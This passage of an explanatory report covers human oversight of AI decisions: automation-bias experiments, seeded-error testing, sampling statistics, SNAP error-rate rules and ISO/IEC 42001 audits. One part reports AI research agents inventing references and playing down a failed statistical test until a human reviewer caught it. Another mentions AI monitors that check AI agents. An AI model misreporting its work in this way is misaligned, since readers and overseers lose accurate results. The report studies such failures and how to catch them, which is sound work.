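The staff did less well when the score was too high. The tool labelled the riskiest calls as mandatory investigations, which staff could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Staff dropped 43% of the calls that were wrongly given this label, but they also dropped 34% of all calls with the label, so on this measure they were only slightly better than chance at spotting the mistakes. The "correct" score is also just what the same model would have produced from correct data. The staff may never have realised that the tool was broken. They had better information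 than was fed into the tool and seem to have used it, as a lender would want its officers to do.

People can also improve on an AI's answers in experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In one experiment they highlight, people working alone identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 90%. The people who saw those answers must have rejected many of the AI's mistakes and accepted its help on birds they didn't know.

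In a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial shows that the failures in the laboratory do not necessarily lead to worse care, but because it compared screening with and without AI, it does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI.

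Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human review at checkpoints by having AI agents carry out complete social-science studies, from the research question to the draft paper. When the agents worked without supervision, 72% of the studies had at least one critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the data did not support. The rate was 16% when a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the final paper.

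The second version also replaced AI-written data analysis with fixed, tested code, so people cannot be credited with the whole improvement. In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested each combination of the two changes on 20 studies. Adding the human checkpoints cut failures from seven studies to four with the fixed code, and from 14 to nine without it. Both results favour the checkpoints, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

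They also counted a study as a failure only if a defective output went forward, so a study that a person stopped for good reason was a success. This is reasonable for research, because an unpublished paper doesn't mislead readers. But a person who stopped everything would have a perfect record by that measure alone, and a lender could not reject every applicant.

In one case, AI agents proposed to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation in the body. Their method assumed that inflammation had followed similar trends in the insured and uninsured groups before the scheme began, but a statistical test clearly showed that it had not. Early drafts played down this result, and the human reviewer at the last checkpoint refused to approve the paper. The reviewer didn't need to be more capable than the AI to catch the problem, because the failed test had already revealed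 it.

### Beating the AI, or not falling below the person

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging whether human review has worked. The first requires people and AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than people working without the AI. The same experiment can meet one standard and fail the other, as in the hotel-review task below, in which people tried to identify fake reviews. The third row comes from a trial in Sánchez's review in which 50 physicians reasoned through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023.

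| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing difficult cases (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Only the bird-watchers met both standards. The other two groups did at least as well as unaided people but worse than the AI, which is the usual pattern. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the work of finding and reading the studies. Across 420 papers, nearly all of them new, they found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The shortfall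 is based on far fewer results than the gain, because most researchers never measured the AI alone.

Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment never matched both the AI's accuracy and their own unaided accuracy in the same block. When the AI was 90% reliable, they lowered its accuracy to 81%. When it became less reliable, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would have been without it.

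A lender choosing between review and full automation needs the first standard. Suppose its underwriters got 7% of applications wrong before it had any AI, the AI alone gets 4% wrong, and the AI with review by loan officers gets 5% wrong. The review passes the second standard because 5% is below 7%, but it fails the first because the officers make the decisions worse overall. The second standard matters more when the AI malfunctions. If the AI's error rate rose to 30% and the officers cut it to 15%, they would halve the errors, but applicants would still be about twice as likely to get a wrong decision as they were before the lender had AI.

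People's unaided performance may also change after they start using AI. In four Polish endoscopy centres that Sánchez discusses, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detector and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covers only the three months before and after, and the mix of patients may have changed. But if the doctors did lose some of their skill, a hospital that based its standard on their unaided performance today would set it too low.

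### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether people or the AI were better at the task made the clearest difference in the 2024 analysis. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird and hotel experiments fit this explanation well, because they shared a design, used AIs with the same 73% accuracy, and differed mainly in how good people were at the task.

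This is a problem for anyone who relies on review, since organisations often adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff. But an officer who is worse than the system on average may be better on particular files, especially when the officer knows something the system doesn't. The child-welfare staff, for example, had heard the call and could look up the correct records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, suggests that judges who outperform algorithms may be better at picking out what is relevant in additional information, although the evidence comes from only 62 judges. Gaudeul and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately gave their AI only information that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had no private knowledge to contribute.

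How hard the output is to check also matters. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped in screening but not in the trial with GPT-4. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its outputs become harder to verify.

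None of this fully explains the mammogram experiment. Those radiologists had the image and rated about 80% of cases correctly without bad advice, yet most of them followed the wrong suggestions. They may have tried less hard because no patient was involved, or the ten correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the later ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the child-welfare staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. A loan officer who learned underwriting from files and can phone the applicant resembles the hotline staff, while one who has only ever seen scores and summaries is closer to the physicians who wore headphones.

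### Remedies

Having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's did not help counter automation bias in a study by Schlicker and colleagues, who had expected it to. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Many who judged first evidently gave up their own answer after seeing the AI's.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier work, making people commit to an answer first or wait for the AI's answer has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in simple one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Loan officers who decide some files before seeing the score may therefore not stand by their answers once they see it.

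Explanations have had similarly mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. For a loan decision, this suggests that pointing to the two entries behind a debt figure would help more than saying "high existing debt". In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect, but in 2026 they found that explanations were associated with better results. They caution that studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways.

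In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI or one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

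The gain from step-by-step reasoning may have had little to do with catching errors. When the AI was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The AI was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which all versions of the AI's output were right or all were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, although it persisted under a different statistical adjustment. Radiologists who saw a third kind of output, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, were about as accurate overall as those without AI. But the list made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. When the AI's first choice was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases.

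There is little direct evidence that training helps reviewers catch AI errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

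*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias in 3.9% of cases among cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 9.0% among the general public. These figures count only people who switched from their first answer to the AI's wrong one. Cadets also differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

There is better evidence that experience in the task itself helps reviewers catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers examined brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as normal without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. Experience helped less in the mammogram experiment, where even the most experienced group lost nearly half of its accuracy. On this evidence,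 a lender would do better to spend its training budget on underwriting than on a general course about AI.

An officer with 96 seconds a file cannot compare a credit file with a payslip, so workloads need some limit, but the right limit is hard to set. At 96 seconds, the pace in Darapaneni and colleagues' example, two officers could get through the lender's 10,000 applications in a month. At ten minutes a file, the lender would need about 11. Some earlier research links time pressure to over-reliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the findings as inconsistent and possibly dependent on the task. More time does not guarantee better review either, since Schlicker and colleagues' participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted. The lender will have to test whether, and by how much, ten minutes a file improves its officers' reviews.

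A lender can measure how often its officers catch errors by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. It might add 50 altered files a month, some with a debt counted twice and others with a missing payslip. If the officers caught 22, their catch rate on these files would be 44%. The lender could measure the false alarm rate with files whose decisions had been carefully verified as correct. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI monitors check most of what AI agents do and pass doubtful cases to people. The test would measure the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the people miss, and how long a fix takes. Nobody has yet run such a test on those human reviewers, or at least published one.

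Seeding errors also lets the lender tell officers what they missed. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. This is sensible, but Dong and colleagues did not tell their experts about the planted errors, so their experiment cannot show whether feedback would have raised the 44%.

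Seeded errors have to resemble the ones the system really makes, or officers will learn to spot the seeds. They should include omissions as well as additions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. Someone also has to remove the altered files before the letters go to applicants.

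## What a sample of reviewed outputs shows about the whole system

An officer who reviews one refused loan application learns whether that refusal was right. If the lender picks several hundred applications at random and has officers review them all, the results also show roughly how often the system is wrong. The officers may review each application the same way in both cases, but only random selection lets the lender generalise to the applications they didn't review.

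### Why random selection matters

In a random sample, every output has a known chance of selection that does not depend on whether the output is wrong. The lender could draw such a sample by numbering the month's 10,000 applications, picking a random starting point between 1 and 33, and taking every 33rd file from there, which gives about 300 files.

Files that a routing rule flags for review are a poor substitute for a random sample of the system's outputs. Human coders disagreed with 55% of the baseline labels that Yorke's confidence rule flagged, compared with 30% of all the baseline labels.

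Complaints are no better for this purpose, because people who appeal are not typical applicants. If appeals double in a month, the system may have got worse, or the lender may have moved the phone number for appeals to the top of the letter. A complaint can still reveal a kind of error nobody had thought to look for, but not how common it is.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose officers check 300 random outputs and find nothing wrong. The system could still make mistakes. If its error rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 outputs would be right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

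Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. If *n* random outputs contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by *n*. A clean sample of 50 gives a limit of 6%, and one of 3,000 gives 0.1%. The limit barely depends on how many outputs the system produced in total, so a clean sample of 300 files gives about the same limit for ten million decisions as for 10,000.

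A small sample with no errors can easily mislead. At our lender, where 4% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors about 13% of the time.

If the sample contains errors, the lender can estimate the error rate directly. Twelve wrong outputs in 300 would give an estimate of 4%, with a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way. The lender could therefore easily miss a rise from 4% to 6% with a sample of this size. It would have to review about four times as many files to halve the margin.

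All of this assumes that the officers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 44%, as in the experiment with teaching videos, then 300 files with no caught errors show only that errors the officers would catch occur in less than about 1% of outputs. The limit for all errors is then about 2.3% (1% divided by 0.44), and the lender would need about 680 files with no caught errors, not 300, to bring it down to 1%. The officers would also raise about 30 false alarms among 300 correct outputs, which somebody would have to clear.

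### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

When reviewers flag some outputs as wrong, the flagged pile contains both real errors and false alarms. If the lender knows how often its officers make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards from the size of the pile to the true error rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the catch rate. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that reviewers leave alone, or one minus the false alarm rate. The formula follows because the flagged share equals the true error rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of correct outputs times the false alarm rate. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

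Our lender's officers flag 11.4% of outputs (11.36% before rounding), with a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.90. The true error rate is therefore (0.1136 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0136 / 0.34 = 4%. A manager who mistook the flagged share for the error rate would overestimate it by a factor of almost three.

Any estimate of the share of faulty outputs across the whole system depends heavily on knowing the false alarm rate. Small changes in the assumed rate produce very different estimates, even when the flagged share and catch rate stay the same.

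| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 9% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 11% | 1.1% |
| 12% | Below zero |

The catch rate affects the estimate much less. Assuming 40% or 50% instead of 44% would change the estimate only to 4.5% or 3.4%. When errors are rare, nearly all outputs are correct, so a small mistake in the assumed rate at which reviewers wrongly flag correct outputs can shift the estimate by more than the true error rate.

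Even if the lender knew both rates exactly, chance alone would give an estimate from 300 files a margin of about 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. The lender can cut the margin to about 3.4 points by having a specialist re-examine the 34 or so files that the officers flag, discarding the false alarms, and dividing the share of confirmed errors by the catch rate.

The lender still has to estimate the catch rate, most likely from seeded errors, and seeds that are too easy to spot would lead it to underestimate its error rate. No correction can help if reviewers flag correct and incorrect outputs equally often, because their flags then contain no information about which outputs are wrong, and the denominator is zero.

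### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A lender that has not seeded errors can instead have two officers separately review the same random sample of files. Suppose the first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 30 in common, and a specialist confirms that all of them are real. Together they have found 80 different errors.

The second officer found 30 of the first officer's 60 errors, or half. If the 50 errors the second officer found are also half of the total, there are about 100 errors, about 20 of which both officers missed. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap: 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

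The calculation assumes that an error the first officer finds is no easier for the second officer to find than any other error. In practice, some errors are easier than others for everybody to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each officer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find 50 errors, with about 41 in common, so together they would find about 59. The formula would give a total of 61, and the lender would believe that its officers had missed two errors when they had missed 41.

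Errors that neither officer can see are worse still, because they don't affect the calculation. If 40 applicants had submitted forged payslips that look perfect on the screen, the officers would still find 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate would still be 100. Two officers with the same training and the same screen are likely to miss the same errors, so the lender should treat the estimate as a minimum. Pairing an officer who sees only the file with one who also phones the applicant would work better. If the officers specialise, with one checking incomes and the other debts, their findings would overlap very little and the estimate would be too high.

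### Small groups and costly errors

A simple random sample contains very few members of a small group. Suppose 400 of the lender's 10,000 applicants are self-employed, and the system gets 10% of their applications wrong, compared with 3.75% of the others. The overall error rate is still 4%. A random sample of 320 files would include about 13 self-employed applicants, probably with one or two errors among them, which is too few to conclude much about the group.

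The lender could instead draw 160 files from the self-employed and 160 from everyone else. It would then expect to find about 16 errors in the first group and six in the second, which is enough to suggest a problem. The same method works for rare but high-stakes decisions, such as the largest loans.

To estimate the overall error rate, the lender has to weight each group's rate by its share of applicants, which gives 4% (0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 3.75%). Adding the two groups together would give 22 errors in 320 files, or 6.9%, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only 4% of applicants. In exchange for the extra detail, the overall figure is less precise, with its margin of error growing from about 2.1 percentage points to 2.8.

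### How SNAP measures its errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Caseworkers at state agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, but the agencies face the same problem as our lender, since they can carefully review only a small share of cases. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses those reviews to calculate an error rate for each state.

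*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires states to draw cases every month and give every household subject to review an equal or known chance of selection. States cannot replace a selected household, so reviewers cannot swap a complicated case for an easy one. States with at least 60,000 participating households must review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if they agree not to challenge the result on the grounds of sample size. States also draw a separate sample of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or terminated.

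State reviewers re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information about its circumstances. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) cites a 2023 USDA estimate that this takes about nine hours a case. The reviewers then work out what the household should have received. In fiscal year 2026, differences of up to $58 do not count as errors.

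Federal reviewers check some of the work. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* puts the state reviews at about 50,000 a year and says that federal staff repeat about half of them, while Bauer and Schanzenbach put the share at about a third. This second review lets USDA correct for mistakes in the first, using a formula in eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*:

corrected overpayment = y + b(X − x)

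Here *y* is the average overpayment that federal reviewers found in the cases they rechecked, *x* is the average state reviewers found in those same cases, and *X* is the average state reviewers found in their full sample. The number *b* measures how much the federal finding tends to change when the state finding changes by a dollar.

Suppose state reviewers find an average overpayment of $12 in the full sample and $11 in the repeated cases, and federal reviewers find $13 in those same repeated cases. If *b* is 0.8, the corrected figure is 13 + 0.8 × (12 − 11), or $13.80. With an average benefit of $200, the state's overpayment rate is 6.9% instead of the 6% its own reviewers found. USDA calculates an underpayment rate in the same way and adds the two, so overpayments and underpayments do not cancel out. A state that overpaid half its households by $60 and underpaid the other half by $60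 would have a very high error rate even though it spent the right amount in total.

The formula treats the federal findings as correct, so it cannot fix mistakes that both sets of reviewers make. The rules do address the risk that states will leave difficult cases unfinished. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, USDA raises its error rate. For example, if a state completed 90%, and its overpayment and underpayment rates each had a standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) of one percentage point, USDA would add 0.2 points to each rate.

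These rules have not always prevented biased results. USDA OIG, the department's inspector general, found that states had weakened the process by using outside consultants and "error review committees" to reduce the errors that reviewers reported. USDA stopped publishing error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 while it investigated, and found data integrity problems that required correction in 42 states (USDA, 2018). Even a random sample can understate the error rate if the people reviewing it have a reason to find fewer errors. A lender whose officers' bonuses depended on the measured error rate could have a similar problem.

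### What states owe

The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments, according to USDA (2026). Until now, the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with high error rates will have to pay part of it from October 2027. *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the schedule.

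| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

An older, much smaller penalty remains in force. It applies only if, for at least the second year in a row, there is a 95% probability that a state's error rate exceeded 105% of the national rate. The state then owes 10% of its benefit spending multiplied by the part of its error rate above 6%. A state that issued $2 billion in benefits with an error rate of 12% would owe $12 million under the old rule and $300 million under the new one.

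The new charges could still change. Congressional negotiators released a bill on 6 December 2026 that would postpone the charges until fiscal year 2030 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*), but Congress has not passed it.

Bauer and Schanzenbach object that the samples are too small for such large penalties. The average standard error of a state's rate is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, while the middle penalty bands are two points wide. Illinois had an estimated rate of 9.91% in fiscal year 2023. They calculate that a new sample drawn under the same conditions would have had a 51% chance of putting the state in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band. Unlike the old penalty, the new law doesn't allow for this uncertainty.

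They want Congress to repeal the charges, and argue that neither a delay nor confidence intervals would solve the problem. The statistical part of their case is strong, but it is an argument against these penalty bands, not against sampling. A three-year average, for instance, would cut the typical standard error to about 0.6 points, though it would be slower to reflect a state's improvement.

The measure also gives states odd incentives. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) shows that modest overpayments lower a state's error rate more than correct payments do. USDA divides errors by total benefits, and an overpayment below the threshold adds to the total without counting as an error. The payment error rate also covers only households that receive benefits, so wrongly turning a family away does not raise it. The separate sample of denials can reveal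 such mistakes, but the new charges do not depend on it. So far, Corinth has found no link between the strength of states' incentives to reduce errors and the decline in their caseloads.

### A simulation of AI-assisted review

States can reduce their SNAP payment error rates by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) uses simulation to compare three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. The third combines the two: reviewers check the AI's flags in order of risk, then search the unflagged cases.

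Chohlas-Wood took errors that quality control reviewers had already found in fiscal year 2024 and assumed which ones an AI would flag. No AI system read any case files for the study. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% in the simulation, the combined method brought 26 below it, compared with 25 for the risk model and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the risk model and the combined method succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time.

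The AI did worse alone because Chohlas-Wood assumed that it could find only errors that leave a trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the AI has nothing to compare. Under narrower and broader assumptions about what it could detect, the AI alone brought between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions below 6%.

Much of the cost advantage also comes from the study's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. The advantage survived changes to these numbers. The study also assumed that 80% of flags are real, but does not list this among the assumptions it varied. At our lender, only about 15% of the officers' doubts concern real errors. If the AI's flags were no better than that, reviewers would have to check more than five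 times as many to find the same errors.

The public data also leave out households found to be ineligible, so most states start with error rates below their official ones, which makes the 6% target easier to reach. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing an AI's flags with human assessments of real case files before running pilots with reviewers. A state that adopted the method would still need its random sample, because reviews of the riskiest cases can correct errors but cannot show how many remain in the rest.

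## How a process audit works

For AI, lawmakers and standards bodies often require each organisation to identify its own risks, set up controls against them and keep evidence that its staff use the controls. A process audit checks that evidence. Each organisation sets its own controls because rules specific enough to help with our lender's credit model would make little sense for a hospital's scan reader or a tax office's chatbot. By contrast, the US Department of Agriculture can tell every state how to sample its SNAP cases and what counts as an error, because the states all run the same programme.

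### Making organisations manage their own risks

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach management-based regulation in 2003. Regulators already used it in food safety, where factories differ so much that no single set of instructions would make all of them safe. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that management-based regulation suits AI for the same reason.

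A regulator writing a fixed rule has to know in advance which actions or results are right. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using racial variables in AI models. A model could still discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban might prevent developers from detecting this. A management-based rule would instead require the developer to look for discrimination, plan how to address it, check whether the remedy works and revise the plan, a cycle managers call "plan-do-check-act". The regulator can then inspect the plan or require an outside audit of it.

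A reviewer looks for gaps in such a plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked the company for more night-time testing. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it illustrates the reviewer's job well. The reviewer would have noticed that the company had not tested the car's sensors enough in the dark, without testing the sensors directly.

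The obvious weakness of this approach is that the organisation makes many of the decisions itself. Coglianese and Crum accept that a company may competently pursue goals the regulator does not share. Our lender could manage its model carefully to maximise profit and still refuse people whom the regulator wants it to serve. Coglianese and Crum therefore consider fixed rules appropriate where the risk is specific. For instance, a regulator can reasonably apply the same test to an AI-assisted braking system as to any other brakes. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, banning some uses outright and requiring organisations to manage risk for others.

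### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the lender

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard based on the same reasoning. An organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can adopt it and then hire a certification body to audit its management system. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) states that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs". Manimbo leads the AI practice at Schellman, a firm that sells these audits, and so has little reason to understate what they cover. The standard requires the lender to decide which risks it will accept but does not set a maximum error rate.

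The lender begins by writing a scope statement, such as "the AI system used to decide personal loan applications". Manimbo says organisations can set the scope as they see fit. The rules for certification bodies are stricter. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces them clause by clause. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the risk assessment covers connections to anything outside the scope, such as a credit agency that supplies data. The lender could probably still certify its loan model and leave out a separate chatbot that handles complaints, so anyone told that the lender "has ISO 42001" would still need to ask which systems the certificate covers.

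The lender then carries out two assessments. The risk assessment lists what could go wrong with the system (such as counting the same debt twice), how likely it is and what the lender will do about it. The impact assessment covers what such failures would do to people, including an applicant who loses a house purchase because of a wrong refusal. A lender that skipped the impact assessment might rate double-counting as a minor risk, because wrongly refusing a good customer costs it only some interest.

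The lender then chooses its controls. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. Mohandas notes in a guide to the annex that they are not all mandatory, but the lender has to explain its choices in a document called a statement of applicability. If it buys its model from a provider, for example, it might argue that some of the controls on developing AI do not apply. The auditor can dispute this if the lender's own staff retrain the model every month.

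The audit has two stages. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) gives typical durations based on experience at Schellman. In stage 1, which takes one or two days, the auditors read the documents, meet the people responsible for the system, and warn the lender of anything that could become a formal finding. The lender usually has four to 12 weeks to deal with these concerns before stage 2. In stage 2, which takes three to nine days or more, the auditors examine what staff actually do.

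In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine records. They might ask a loan officer what she does when she disagrees with the score, and compare her answer with the written procedure. They might also pick one complaint, such as the one from the applicant whose car loan the system counted twice, and follow it through the lender's files. The records should show who investigated, whether anyone searched for other applicants with the same problem, who approved the fix and whether anyone tested it. Following one case can expose a breakdown between departments that no department's own documents would reveal.

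The auditors have time to check only a small part of the records. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, calculates audit time from the number of employees involved in the AI system's life cycle, then adjusts it for factors such as the system's complexity, the sensitivity of its use and the lender's reliance on outside suppliers. NSAI does not list the number of decisions as a factor, so if our lender grew from 10,000 applications a month to 100,000 without hiring anyone, its next audit might be no longer than the last.

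When the auditors find that the lender has not met a requirement, they record a "nonconformity" and cite the requirement and the evidence. For example, the lender's policy may require the head of credit risk to review the monitoring report every quarter, while the minutes show a review in only two of the four quarters. The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. The lender has to work out why it missed the reviews and what it will change.

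Under NABCB's checklist, what the certification body must do about a finding depends on whether the auditors class it as major or minor. For a minor finding, it only needs to accept the lender's plan for fixing it. For a major one, it must verify the fix before issuing a certificate, and if it cannot do so within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

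The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, which Tamura puts at two to five days or more. The auditors review changes, complaints, the lender's internal audits and whether the lender dealt with earlier findings. They often examine only a sample of the controls, whereas the first audit covers all those in scope. The certification body may also visit at short notice after a complaint, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

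The lender receives a written report that the public usually does not see. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but nearly everything else about the lender is confidential. A refused applicant can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the lender's management system is working but cannot give her the loan.

### Who may issue the certificate

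A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies (ISO, 2025). It adds rules about AI to the general rules for certifying management systems. National accreditation bodies, such as NABCB, can use it to decide which certification bodies are competent. ISO published it in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first certification bodies worked without it.

BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. It says hundreds of British firms offer to assess AI, and many of them also develop AI. BSI sells certification, so it may benefit commercially from stricter entry requirements, but an AI developer that audits its customers or competitors does have a conflict of interest.

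The new standard deals with some of these conflicts. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, or do the same work under another name, such as "assessment". It may give public training courses and check whether a client is ready for the audit. It may not outsource the audit, and it needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

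Auditors need at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and experience of auditing other management systems. Each auditor must know about AI, but technical knowledge of the particular system can be spread across the team. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, a certification body can appoint a team leader who has experience of information-security audits instead of AI audits. These qualifications are sensible for judging how the lender manages its model, but one year of work related to AI would not normally qualify somebody to validate the model.

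Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the lender will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the lender grants access. Under the standard, the certification body decides whether the auditors need the material, and a body that examines only policies and logs will rarely need the source code.

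The certificate must state that it does not authorise the lender to label products, processes or services. Advertising "loans decided by certified AI" would therefore be a misuse of the certificate. ISO notes that a separate product certification scheme can take a management certificate into account, but the product would still need to meet that scheme's requirements.

### Guidance without a certificate

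The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, covers many of the same topics. It is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. The framework groups the work into four functions. For our lender, "govern" would include deciding who can stop the model, "map" would include identifying who could suffer from a wrong refusal, "measure" would include testing the error rate, and "manage" would include deciding what to do about the results.

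The NIST framework addresses measurement quite directly but, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The lender can also adopt only the parts it finds useful. This makes the framework easier to start with than a certifiable standard, but it also makes the statement "we follow the NIST framework" much harder to interpret. An internal auditor or a customer could still use it for a process audit if they first turned the relevant guidance into criteria the lender could fail.

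### A control on paper and in practice

Auditors distinguish between the design of a control and its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if following it would deal with the risk. It operates effectively if people followed it and it worked as intended throughout the audit period. According to Tamura, stage 1 of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit concentrates on design and stage 2 on operating effectiveness.

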